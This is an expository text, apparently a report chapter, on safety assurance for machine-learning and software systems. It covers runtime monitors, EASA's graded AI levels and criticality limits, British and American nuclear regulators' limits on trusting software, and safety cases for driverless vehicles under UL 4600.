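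The limits must also cover every serious harm. A monitor that only prevents collisions would let a car drive into a closed area. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested this kind of problem by injecting faulty high-level commands, and found that vehicle-level safety checks alone could not keep the mission correct. Its proposed monitor also checks whether the mission's rules allow each command.

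A better learned model would need fewer interventions, but this would not by itself justify wider limits. To give the drone more freedom, its developers would have to extend what the monitor can detect and what the fallback can handle, or reduce the harm that the drone could do. They could count the model's reliability as a reason for wider limits only if the evidence for it met the assurance level required for the extra authority.

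## How European aviation grades AI by human authority and by criticality

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades an AI system's authority separately from the harm its failure could cause. Developers of a learned system for aircraft or air traffic control give it an AI level, which describes what it may decide and do relative to its human user. They also give it an ordinary assurance level, such as a DAL, based on how severe the effects of a failure could be. Both grades affect the evidence they must produce.

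EASA described the scheme in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper is non-binding guidance for developers preparing applications, but EASA may refer to it in individual certification projects.

### AI levels

Issue 02 defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. As the AI level rises, the person has less power to approve or override what the system does.

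| AI level | What the system does | What the person can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Makes every decision | Sorting engine recordings |
| 1A | Improves the information a person sees | Decides and acts | Predicting an aircraft's climb rate for a controller |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | Decides and acts | Proposing a radio frequency that the pilot can accept or amend |
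| 2A | Carries out actions, and may decide, in a predefined role | Can check every decision and stop every action | Continuing an automatic landing unless the pilot chooses to go around |
| 2B | Makes some decisions itself and shares changing tasks with the person | Can intervene in every action | A virtual co-pilot that talks with the human pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts | Can override it after an alert, when safety requires | A drone fleet whose operator can end one drone's flight |
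| 3B | Decides and acts | Nothing, because no user is involved | A delivery drone that flies unsupervised |

The examples for Levels 1B to 3A come from EASA, and the others illustrate its definitions. Level 0 is a later addition, included in EASA's (2026) paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026.

Designers fix in advance which tasks a Level 2A system performs, whereas at Level 2B the pilot and the system can reassign tasks during the flight. In one of EASA's examples, the system manages speed during a descent while the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude and trim. EASA considers the pilot to have full authority at Level 2A but partial authority at Level 2B.

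A system's AI level does not change during a flight, because it reflects the most the system can ever do. A virtual co-pilot that only reads out checklists during cruise but can take over the landing would get its level from the landing. If developers are unsure between two levels, they should assume the higher one.

The boundary between Levels 1B and 2A may cause disputes. Suppose a pilot presses a button to accept a proposed radio frequency and the radio then tunes itself. Issue 02 gives accepting such a proposal as an example of Level 1B, and a note allows some automatic action at Level 1. But it also puts automatic action at Level 2A, even when the person has made the decision. Developers who followed the rule for doubtful cases would choose Level 2A, although the pilot made the only decision.

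Under Issue 02, only systems that use machine learning have an AI level. MCAS could move the 737 MAX's stabilizer repeatedly, but it followed written rules, so it would have had no AI level.

### Why authority and criticality need separate grades

A system with no authority can still be safety-critical. A learned altimeter that only displayed a number would be Level 1A, but it would need DAL A if the same false reading on both pilots' displays could cause a crash. By contrast, a learned system that adjusted the cabin lighting without supervision would be Level 3B, and its failure might have no effect on safety.

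EASA therefore uses both the AI level and criticality to decide which objectives apply. In comments reported in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes safety impact as an additional criterion for adjusting the assurance requirements, as it is for conventional systems.

In the conference paper, EASA also says that the assurance effort should match both the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. If someone fully and independently verifies an AI tool's output, the tool may need no qualification. Pilots in cloud cannot check an altimeter that uses machine learning by looking outside, so the altimeter would need either strong evidence that it is reliable or an independent instrument beside it.

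The US military matrix merges severity and control into a single index. EASA keeps separate grades, so a reviewer can see whether developers must meet an objective because a failure could kill people or because a person has to work closely with the system.

### How the two grades select the objectives

EASA divides its objectives into four blocks. Developers always carry out the first, trustworthiness analysis, where they describe the system and its users and assess safety, security and ethics. The other three cover assurance of the AI, human factors, and the risks that remain when developers cannot fully explain a model. The grades for human authority and criticality can both change how much work these three blocks require.

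Under Objective CO-01, developers should list the system's users, with their roles, responsibilities and expected training. The objective belongs to the first block, so it would apply to the cabin lighting as well as the altimeter.

The objectives for human-AI teaming depend more on the AI level. A virtual co-pilot at Level 2B must be able to communicate, because it and the pilot can reassign tasks safely only if each can track what the other is doing. The altimeter would not need this ability, even at DAL A. The AI level also affects parts of the ethics assessment. Slides by EASA's representative in Southeast Asia mark some ethics objectives as applying from Level 1 and others only from Level 2 (Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*).

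Criticality matters more for Objective LM-04, which concerns limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data. EASA considers the methods for meeting this objective especially immature for unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data. Partly for this reason, it initially restricts unsupervised learning to components at DAL D.

### Learning assurance

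Learning assurance is EASA's version of development assurance for trained models. EASA defines it as planned, systematic work to show with adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements, perform well on data it was not trained on, and remain reliable in all foreseeable conditions.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements on the way down and verification on the way up. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about EASA's newest paper, explains that EASA adds a second V to make a W. The first V covers the data and the model, and the second covers the model's implementation in the aircraft.

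Suppose developers want a camera and a neural network to find the runway during an approach.

1. They define the operational domain for the whole system, such as daylight approaches to paved runways with at least 5 km of visibility. They then turn it into a more detailed operational design domain for the network, with ranges for the sun's angle, the camera's tilt and the brightness of the image.
2. They specify the data. The images must represent those conditions, with accurate labels and records of where each image came from. The training and test images must be independent, because a network could otherwise pass the test by remembering an approach it had already seen.
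3. They train the network, compare candidate versions on a separate validation set, and freeze the version they choose.
4. They verify the trained model on new images. They also check that small disturbances, such as a dirty lens, do not make it lose the runway.
5. They install the model on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because the installed version may behave differently from the one they trained.

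The fifth step matters because a network's output can change when it is installed on an aircraft. Suppose part of a network reports a runway whenever 0.46 × contrast − 0.40 is above zero. At a contrast of 0.85, the result is −0.009, so it reports no runway. If the aircraft's computer rounds 0.46 to 0.5 to save memory, the result becomes 0.025, and the installed network reports a runway that the trained network did not.

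The operational design domain, the set of conditions developers prepared a system for, partly replaces the tracing of requirements to code. Developers can show that the system was operating within those conditions, but this is weaker evidence than conventional tracing. For example, a warehouse detector can miss workers in dark overalls while operating within the conditions its developers specified.

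The fourth step is difficult for mathematical reasons. Suppose training selects one model from K possible versions, using n independent examples. A standard formula gives the following limit with 95% confidence:

Error rate on new data ≤ error rate on training data + √((ln K + 3) ÷ 2n)

A network with one million eight-bit weights has 2^8,000,000 possible versions. With 100,000 training images, the last term is about 5.3. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this limit gives no useful information. Tighter formulas exist for some networks, but developers cannot assume that one will work for theirs.

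A separate test set gives a much better limit. If the network makes no errors on 100,000 independent test images, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 3 in 100,000, which is still three times the hourly target for a major failure condition. If there were one approach per flight hour and every error caused such a condition, developers would need about 300,000 independent approaches without an error to show that the network meets that target.

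EASA acknowledges that machine learning brings new sources of uncertainty into safety assessment. In Issue 02, it asks developers to define performance measures, analyse the sources of uncertainty, and work out what happens when the system receives data from outside its domain. The general aim is for the system to be at least as safe as a conventional equivalent.

### The initial limit on criticality

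EASA also limits how critical a learned component may be. The limit applies to "AI/ML constituents". Each constituent contains at least one hardware or software item with a trained model, plus the conventional items that prepare the model's inputs and process its outputs.

- For supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, EASA will initially accept only applications whose AI constituents contain no items at DAL A or B. The equivalent exclusions in the air traffic schemes are software assurance levels (SWAL) 1 and 2, and assurance levels (AL) 1, 2 and 3.
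- For unsupervised learning, it will initially accept only items at DAL D, SWAL 4 or AL 5.
- Developers should not reduce the assurance level of any item inside an AI constituent.

EASA says the limit exists because there is little operating experience with its guidance for supervised learning, and because methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels are not yet available. It plans to revisit the limit as experience grows.

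The limit excludes the learned altimeter, even though the altimeter would have no authority. The limit is the same from Level 1A to Level 2B, so leaving the decision to a pilot does not allow developers to use a supervised model at DAL B.

Having a pilot can still indirectly affect whether a system falls within the limit. If analysts class a failure as major because they expect the crew to cope, as Boeing did with MCAS, the system normally needs only DAL C, which is within the limit for supervised learning. The restriction therefore protects people only if analysts have judged the crew's response correctly.

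The limit also affects where designers put a monitor. Because the AI constituent cannot contain any DAL A item, even a conventional one, a conventional monitor built to DAL A would have to be a separate part of the system.

The ban on reducing levels stops developers from putting two networks in one AI constituent and building each to a lower standard. Its effect on a network beside an independent conventional system is less clear. Aviation's general rules could allow a conventional altitude system at DAL A and an independent learned one at DAL C. One assessor could treat DAL C as the learned system's original level and accept it under the limit, while another could treat it as a reduction from DAL A and reject it.

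### From guidance to rules

EASA published its first rulemaking proposal on AI, *NPA 2025-07*, on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The consultation was open for three months, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

The proposal is general and does not amend the rules for individual parts of aviation. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to connect the framework to those rules. In September 2026, EASA was moving towards these domain-specific requirements (Ryan, 2026, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

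EASA told Halldale that the framework limits criticality at first and does not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. Developers may retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a documented change process. Organisations must monitor the system in service for falling performance and new risks.

A joint working group of the industry standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE, WG-114/G-34, has been developing a common standard, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. EASA says in Issue 02 that it will use such standards to complete part of its accepted methods. Without agreed methods, a developer may know which objective to meet but not what evidence would satisfy EASA.

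EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The proposed issue adds guidance on Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which reasons from stored knowledge).

At Level 3, the user may be remote or absent. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the proposal provides for oversight either by a remote person, who may intervene after an alert, or by an independent "operational oversight system" that takes that person's place. The second option resembles a monitor and raises the same questions about detection and independence.

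The blog post also reports that the proposal allows ready-made models, including large language models, under strict limits on criticality, and excludes artificial general intelligence because no one can currently certify it. This leaves little room for a general-purpose agent in a critical role, even one that performs well in tests.

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA did not expect to approve Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, or Level 3B systems before 2050.

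### Credit for a net safety benefit

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes a proposal in Issue 03 to set a system's assurance level one lower than severity would otherwise require if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take a system below a set minimum level, and an EASA governance board would judge each case.

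Suppose a learned detector warns pilots about small aircraft they might not see. Without it, a fleet would have ten collisions over a long period. The detector would prevent six of them but cause one new collision through a misleading warning, leaving five. If the consequences of its failure required DAL B, the current limit would exclude it. Lowering the requirement by one level, to DAL C, would allow EASA to consider it. Refusing the detector because its evidence fell short of DAL B would mean ten collisions instead of five.

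However, developers must show the benefit before they receive the reduction. The six prevented collisions depend on the detector working well, and a lower assurance level would require less evidence that it does. Developers could gather evidence by running the detector during real flights without showing its warnings to the pilots. The blog post says that EASA allows for such "shadow operations". They would show how often the detector found other aircraft, but not how pilots would respond to its warnings.

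The proposal also departs from established practice, in which the required level depends only on what happens when the system fails and a good record does not lower it. If EASA adopted the proposal, reviewers would need to see the original level, the reduced level and the evidence for the benefit. Otherwise, they could mistake a DAL C function for one whose failure could be no worse than major.

### The pilots' objection

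The European Cockpit Association, which represents European pilots, wants a firmer limit on AI's authority. It told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers, and cautioned against rules that could grant AI operational authority, "even limited", where safety is critical.

In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European Cockpit Association and the international pilots' federation IFALPA would allow AI to present options, with its confidence in each and an explanation of how it selected them. The pilot would choose an option, if any, and start the action. The pilot could also override any automation that used the AI's output.

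In EASA's terms, this would permit many Level 1 systems and might permit a Level 2A system that carried out a plan the pilot had chosen. It would exclude everything at Level 3, as well as the virtual co-pilot at Level 2B, because the co-pilot makes some decisions itself.

ECA and IFALPA object partly because it may be unclear who is liable when a pilot and an AI system share decisions. Pilots might then choose actions that protect them from blame instead of the safest ones. EASA says the user keeps oversight and remains accountable at Level 2, but it also describes the user's authority at Level 2B as partial. A pilot could therefore be accountable for a decision that the system made, which is the situation the pilots' groups want to avoid. EASA acknowledges that the transfer of authority at Level 3 needs special consideration.

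EASA argues that graded authority lets low-risk uses advance while applying stronger safeguards to critical ones. Its limit on criticality also bars learned components at DAL A or B from early Level 2B systems. A complete ban on AI authority would prevent some useful low-risk automation without making advisory tools safe. ECA and IFALPA recognise that pilots may rely too heavily on these tools and neglect their own senses.

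Both sides rely on the pilot's ability to override the system, but having an override did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes. EASA says that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. For a Level 2B co-pilot, trials that surprise pilots with realistic combinations of failures would be better evidence than a description of the override button.

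### The American approach

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out general principles and has no equivalent of EASA's AI levels. It favours working within existing aviation safety rules and introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. It also distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn in service.

The roadmap advises against treating AI as a person. A "virtual co-pilot" that shares goals and authority with a human fits this advice poorly. Under the American approach, engineers would treat the same product as aircraft equipment and assess what its failure could do. They would have to consider the pilot's role as part of that hazard assessment, but they would not grade it separately.

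The FAA and EASA are working together on related approvals. In June 2026 they said their leaders would track certification pathways and flight deck automation in regular reviews (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

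## How nuclear regulators classify safety functions and limit trust in software

Nuclear regulators, like other regulators, grade safety functions by the consequences of failure. For the most serious accidents, British regulators also limit how much protection a plant can claim from a single computer system. A plant that needs more protection must add a different kind of system, however good the evidence for the first.

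### From function to equipment

Under international nuclear guidance, engineers first sort functions into categories by their importance to safety, then classify the systems that perform those functions. Each class has its own standards for design and checking. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide SSG-30 describes this procedure for whole plants, and IEC 61226 covers instrumentation and control.

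Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses categories A, B and C for functions and classes 1, 2 and 3 for systems, with A and 1 the most demanding. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) tells inspectors to start from how often a fault is likely to occur and what radiation harm could follow. A category B function would normally go to a class 2 system.

If a pump stops and the flow of coolant through a reactor falls, the protection system must quickly insert the control rods, which stop the chain reaction. If it failed, the fuel could overheat and release radioactive material, so shutdown is a category A function and needs a class 1 system. The same plant has a screen that shows how turbine temperatures have changed during the day. If the screen went blank, operators could read other instruments, so analysts might put its function in category C and the screen itself in class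 3. The function would need a higher category if an emergency procedure required operators to start a cooling pump when the screen showed a certain temperature.

| What ONR expects | Reactor shutdown, class 1 | Plant display, class 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear software standard | IEC 60880 | IEC 62138 |
| Methods from IEC 61508 | SIL 4 | SIL 1 |
| Analysis of the source code | Design review, control and data flow, boundary values, formal inspection, run-time errors | Possibly a design review alone |
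| Code that tests must exercise | Every line, branch and path | Every line |
| Claim that is acceptable at first | 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 1 failure in 10 years |
| Best claim with a strong case | 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 1 failure in 100 years |

IEC 61513 adds general requirements for the systems as a whole. Class 2 systems need SIL 2 methods, and the lowest failure rate that can be claimed for them is 1 in 1,000 demands. ONR has no grade that calls for SIL 3 methods. It initially expects SIL 4 methods for every class 1 system, including those that only need to meet the SIL 3 failure rate.

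### A ceiling on credit

The case for a computer-based safety system has two parts. The builders must show what ONR calls "production excellence", which covers design methods, quality management and testing from the specification to the commissioned system. A team independent of the supplier then examines the finished product, preferably with different tools. If this team finds many faults, the plant's owner must correct them, search the production process for similar mistakes, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence.

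For a class 1 system, engineers should also translate the machine code back into a form they can compare with the specification. They may run about 46,000 tests without a failure. A reactor protection system may spend a year on trial at the site before commissioning with radioactive material.

Even after all this work, ONR will not credit any single computer-based safety system with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 demands. The SIL 4 band runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, so builders must use SIL 4 methods to claim the weakest result in the band. ONR would consider a lower figure if software engineering improved enough to support one. It may also let analysts use a lower best estimate in a risk model of the whole plant, but not to justify the system itself.

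In the industrial and aviation schemes, developers usually have to provide more evidence about the same system when the consequences of failure are worse. Aviation regulators do not allow designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, but they accept DAL A development as the main defence against mistakes in shared software. ONR does not accept a claimed failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for one computer, however much evidence supports it. If a plant needs a failure probability of 1 in a million, its owner must get the remaining factor of 100 from another system that is unlikely to fail for the same reasons.

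Unless owners provide a robust justification, ONR generally credits a computer-based system with a failure probability no better than about 3 in 10.

Owners also cannot claim a large risk reduction by multiplying several small ones. If three ordinary control systems each stop a fault 9 times in 10, ONR expects owners to claim that together they make the fault at most about 10 times rarer, rather than the 1,000 times that multiplication would give. The three systems might contain similar software mistakes, and an exaggerated reduction could make the main protection function look less important than it is.

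### Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk, shows how a second system can provide the missing protection. In 1989 a member of Parliament asked whether it was wise to rely solely on computers to protect the reactor. The minister replied that it would have two protection systems, according to Hansard (1989), the parliamentary record. A computer-based primary system would guard against all faults, and a secondary system without computers would guard against the more likely ones.

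Each system had four channels and acted when two of them agreed, as Betts and Welbourne (1992) explain in *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications*. One broken channel could therefore neither prevent nor cause a shutdown, but the arrangement would not help if all four channels contained the same mistake.

The two systems together were allowed to fail once in 10 million demands. ONR gives the typical division of this target:

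- Primary system: 1 failure in 1,000 demands
- Secondary system: 1 failure in 10,000 demands
- Both fail: 0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.0000001

The computer-based system received less credit than the simpler hardware, although it covered more faults. Showing with 99% confidence that a single system has at most a 1 in 10 million chance of failing per demand would require testing it on about 46 million demands without a failure.

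An example with invented fault rates shows why the secondary system did not have to cover everything. If a common fault occurred once a year, the two systems together would fail to stop it about once in 10 million years. If a rare fault occurred once in 10,000 years, the primary system alone would fail to stop it at about the same rate.

The multiplication is valid only if the two systems do not tend to fail on the same demands. ONR says that justifying such a low combined figure was a major issue during the design and construction of Sizewell B. The argument relied on the secondary system being simple and based on hardware. *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system* (Daly and Orme, 1992) reported that both systems met their reliability requirements. The allowance for common-cause failures, rather than the calculated rate of random failures, limited the claims.

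Although there was a second system, inspectors would not let the owner, Nuclear Electric, operate the primary system's software without an acceptable safety case, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard's *Sizewell B*. Hansard (1992) records that in December 1992 an MP was still asking what progress the inspectors had made in validating the system against the latest international standards.

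Later designs for British plants still included a secondary system without computers. The developers of the UK EPR, the reactor design for Hinkley Point C, added one, according to the revision history of EDF Energy's *Class 1 Instrumentation and Control systems*. When ONR assessed the UK HPR1000, a Chinese design, it recorded significant shortfalls in the evidence of production excellence for a class 1 computer platform. It considered the plan to address them suitable and found that a hardware-based secondary system provided adequate diversity.

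ONR still considers it an open question whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems are independent enough to justify multiplying their failure probabilities. It therefore expects a simple hardware system wherever a function needs a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 and its failure could cause a large release of radioactive material. It may accept two different computer systems as a special case, after a review of the science and precedents and an independent assessment of what could make both fail.

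### Common-cause failure in American plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks what would happen if the software failed. *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022) traces the concern about protection systems to the mid-1960s. Digital equipment made this concern more pressing because redundant channels may run identical software.

Under a policy the commission adopted in 1993, applicants assume that a shared software fault occurs at the same time as each event in the plant's accident analysis. If the fault could disable a safety function, the plant must have another means of protection that is unlikely to fail for the same reason. The control room must also have separate displays and manual controls for critical functions, such as shutting down the reactor and cooling its core.

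The policy is less strict in other respects. Analysts may use realistic assumptions instead of worst-case ones, and the alternative means of protection need not meet the full requirements for safety equipment. For the stopped pump, the alternative might be a separate shutdown system already in the plant, or a button that an operator presses. For the button, the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) recommends that the signal enter the circuit beyond any equipment that the software fault could disable. It also requires the applicant to show through a human factors evaluation that operators can respond reliably in the time available. Boeing's tests of pilots' responses to MCAS would have been poor evidence of this because they left out the other alarms.

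In May 2023 the commission approved a change that lets applicants use risk calculations to argue that a plant does not need a second automatic system. Suppose a digital controller must start an emergency pump once in 100 years, and unrelated safeguards fail to prevent damage 1 time in 10,000 when the pump does not start. Even if the software fails every time, the damage rate is:

0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001, or once in a million years

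An applicant could argue that this risk is too small to justify another system, without claiming anything about the software's reliability. At least for the most important systems, the applicant may not argue that good design makes software failure unlikely. Dorman explains that the NRC's staff lack the experience to trust estimates of how likely software is to fail, although they trust calculations that deliberately overstate the risk.

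The Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association, also wanted to use risk calculations to decide whether a plant needed the separate control-room displays and controls. The staff considered this impractical because operators could not take over without them. But in the NRC's *SRM-SECY-22-0076 Digital I&C Guidance Development* (2023), the commission allowed applicants to propose a different approach if the plant's design was equally safe.

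The NRC's 2024 guidance matches the depth of review to three grades of safety significance. A reactor shutdown system gets the most rigorous assessment. A control room chiller needs less, because operators have other ways to control the temperature and can shut down the plant if necessary. For a system in the lowest grade, applicants may not need a detailed assessment if they show that its failure could not disable a safety function or create a condition that the plant could not reasonably handle.

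Applicants can also avoid assuming a software failure by testing the system completely, which requires covering every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the logic. This is an option only for very simple devices. A device with 20 on-off inputs already has about a million input combinations and about a trillion possible sequences of two combinations.

Reviewers must consider unwanted actions as well as failures to act. An emergency cooling system might start only one of its pumps while indicating to operators that all were running. The NRC warns that operators could take longer to correct this than to correct a complete failure to start.

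In December 2025 the NRC proposed adopting a newer engineering standard that would explicitly require designers to address common-cause failures in safety systems. *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) does not prescribe a method for doing so and keeps the 2023 policy. In July 2026 the agency proposed a wider overhaul of reactor licensing that, according to Power Magazine, includes more risk-informed alternatives to prescriptive requirements.

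### Whether caution delayed upgrades

The nuclear industry complains that this caution makes digital upgrades slow and expensive, and so keeps ageing analogue equipment in service. Researchers in a US Department of Energy programme support part of this argument in *An integrated risk assessment process*, which describes common-cause software failure as a remaining obstacle to approving digital technology. The Nuclear Energy Institute's two proposals for a revised policy in 2022 also show that companies wanted change.

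This evidence shows that the policy made approval harder, but not how many plants kept old equipment because of it. Owners may also postpone an upgrade because of its cost or how long the reactor would be shut down. A proper test would compare planned and completed upgrades before and after the rules changed.

The regulators agree that digital systems can improve safety, so delay postpones safety gains as well as costing money. Dorman says modern digital equipment is more reliable, but also maintains that the 1993 policy worked. The NRC points to its programme for modernising the rules, which had introduced simpler reviews for less important systems before the 2023 change.

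In the 1990s, the NRC commissioned a review from the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body. According to Nuclear News (2021), the reviewers agreed with the NRC that common-cause software failures were credible and that plants needed diverse protection. They also told the NRC to keep revisiting how it judged whether a plant had enough diversity, which is the part of the policy most open to dispute.

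### Machine learning under the existing rules

ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) examined whether British rules suited machine learning. It found that the general principles were strong but the detailed guidance would need interpretation and further justification. Methods for validating trained models were still under development. The study mostly considered models that finish learning before they enter service, because a model that keeps learning could become unsafe later. It recommended a regulatory framework for AI, new guidance on data, and research into system designs that could contain a model's errors.

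ONR's limits on computer-based systems already affect learned components. Suppose a plant's owner wants a neural network to detect early signs of overheating and shut down the reactor. Without a robust justification, inspectors would assume that it missed about 3 cases in 10. To claim the reliability of a class 1 system, the owner would have to supply evidence such as source-code analysis and a comparison of the machine code with the specification, which reveal little about what a network has learned. Even if the owner found a convincing substitute for this evidence, inspectors would assume that the network missed at least 1 case in 10,000.

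In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper sorts uses of AI by how significant a failure would be and how autonomous the system is. An AI tool that helps engineers design a safety system could cause serious harm through an unnoticed error, but the engineers have time to check its work. If AI controlled the reactor or its protection system, people might not have time to check, so either the AI would have to work properly or a more robust system would have to contain its failures.

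This resembles EASA's separation of authority from criticality but does not assign objectives or levels of evidence. The three regulators state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and one regulator's approval of a use would not bind the others.

The design advice from CNSC, ONR and NRC is close to the reasoning behind Sizewell B's secondary system. They suggest that in many applications it may be effective to put the simplest possible technology alongside the AI to stop unknown failures from causing harm. They expect AI to be very hard to justify where conventional technology could not do this, or where the consequences would be very severe. They are more open to AI that handles hazardous material in a sealed glove box, where the reduction in workers' radiation dose could far outweigh a negligible risk of damage to the box.

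AI outside a safety function can still affect one. The joint paper describes an AI system that analyses a turbine's maintenance records and recommends less maintenance. The turbine might then shut down unexpectedly more often, and each time the reactor might have to shut down too. If a protection system that fails 1 time in 10,000 were needed twice a year instead of once, it would fail once in 5,000 years instead of once in 10,000.

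In 2023 the NRC expected licence applications involving AI within a few years, according to Nuclear News' *NRC issues strategic plan for reviewing AI in nuclear applications* (2023). The NRC reviewed its existing rules in October 2024 and found them generally sufficient for AI, though some areas needed clarification.

The AI uses that the NRC described on a web page in November 2026 are mainly research projects to support its own work. They include planning inspections, analysing regulatory documents and assessing cyber security. With French and German partners, the agency is also studying how language models can classify reports of events at nuclear plants, with experts making the final judgement. None of these projects gives AI control of a safety function. An error could still affect safety indirectly, for example if a misclassified report led inspectors to overlook a recurring fault.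 The 2024 joint paper describes AI for reactor control and protection only as a possible use.

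## Safety cases in place of fixed levels for autonomous vehicles

Nuclear regulators settle many questions before they see a design, such as how much reliability an owner may claim for one computer. Regulators of driverless vehicles have settled far fewer, and several instead ask the developer for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for a stated use and environment. The developer chooses much of the argument and evidence, and reviewers judge whether the case is convincing.

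### A safety case for a shuttle

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle between a railway station and a hospital. The shuttle would travel 2 km on public streets at up to 20 km/h, only in daylight and never in snow. The company's main claim is that the shuttle poses no unreasonable risk to anyone on this route in these conditions. Nobody can test that claim directly, so the company divides it into smaller ones.

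| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The shuttle detects anyone in its path at least 10 metres ahead | Tests on new recordings from the route, in all permitted weather and light |
| It can stop within 7 metres | Brake tests with a full load on wet roads |
| It stops if a sensor or computer fails | Tests with deliberately introduced faults |
| It stops if it leaves its route or the weather becomes unsuitable | Tests of the position monitor and weather sensors |

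In the argument, the company explains why this evidence is enough. At 20 km/h, the shuttle travels about 2.8 metres in the half-second before it brakes and another 3.9 metres while braking at 4 metres per second squared, so it stops in under 7 metres, with 3 metres to spare. However, it could not stop in time if someone stepped out from behind a parked van 5 metres ahead. The company could close this gap by limiting the shuttle to 10 km/h beside parked vehicles, where it would stop in under 2.5 metres.

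*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes Goal Structuring Notation, a common way to draw such arguments. The diagrams break claims into smaller ones until evidence supports each one directly, and they show the assumptions and conditions behind the claims. If the company wanted to run the shuttle at night, reviewers could see which branches needed new evidence.

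The last two claims treat stopping as safe. A reviewer could object that a stopped shuttle might block an ambulance. In July 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) warned developers that driverless vehicles had blocked ambulances and driven into active emergency scenes, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). NHTSA called the problem a "functional insufficiency", not a rare edge case.

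The shuttle would be stopping as designed, so more brake tests would not answer the objection. The company could train it to recognise sirens and pull over. If the shuttle did so in all of 300 independent, realistic trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 1 in 100. The company could instead move the route to a street that ambulances don't use, which would remove most of the problem without adding another learned component. Roadworks might still divert ambulances onto that street, so the company would also need an agreement with the hospital to suspend the service during diversions.

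### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is an American standard for judging the safety cases of autonomous vehicles. Underwriters Laboratories, a non-profit standards body, published it in 2020 and released a second edition in March 2022. A case must address risk analysis, design, testing, data, software tools and the vehicle's whole life, including maintenance. Slides by the safety company Edge Case Research (2020) also list emergency responders, faults in roads and data networks, and what happens when a vehicle leaves its operational design domain.

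The standard requires specific documents, such as a log of hazards, but UL accepts any reasonable method of finding the hazards. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, on the blog Safe Autonomy, explains that the standard provides criteria for judging a case rather than a template for writing one. According to The Robot Report, the standard gives no guidance on human supervision. If an attendant had to take over the shuttle in an emergency, the company would need guidance from another source for that part of the case.

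UL states that UL 4600 sets neither pass/fail criteria nor an acceptable level of risk. It would be hard to write a single test for both a 20 km/h shuttle and a motorway lorry, especially if their developers used different technology. The assessment therefore focuses on whether the safety case is reasonably complete and well formed. A company could write a thorough case for a level of risk that the public would reject, so someone else has to decide what is acceptable.

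Companies show conformance through a self-audit and an independent assessment. The independent assessor may be a company employee, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. An employee may understand the vehicle better than an outsider, but has more to lose by delaying its launch. A regulator who relies on the assessment should therefore ask who did it and who that person reports to.

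### Testing the case's assumptions in service

UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which measure whether the vehicle is behaving safely and whether the assumptions in its safety case are true. Suppose the shuttle's case assumes that someone will step out less than 10 metres ahead of it at most once per 1,000 km. In its first month, the shuttle drives 2,000 km and records 14 such events, when the case assumed at most two. Nobody has been hurt, but the assumption is wrong, and the company should slow the shuttle or revise the case before someone is.

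A useful indicator has to predict harm. In October 2026 the European Commission presented an analysis of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Estimated time to a collision scored 0.832. The records came from human drivers, and a driverless vehicle may crash after different warning signs. Neither measure would detect harms other than crashes, such as a shuttle blocking ambulances.

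### AMLAS and the learned component

The shuttle's first claim depends on a learned detector, which needs its own detailed argument. Researchers at the University of York developed a method for this called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Paterson and colleagues illustrate its six stages with a detector for stop signs.

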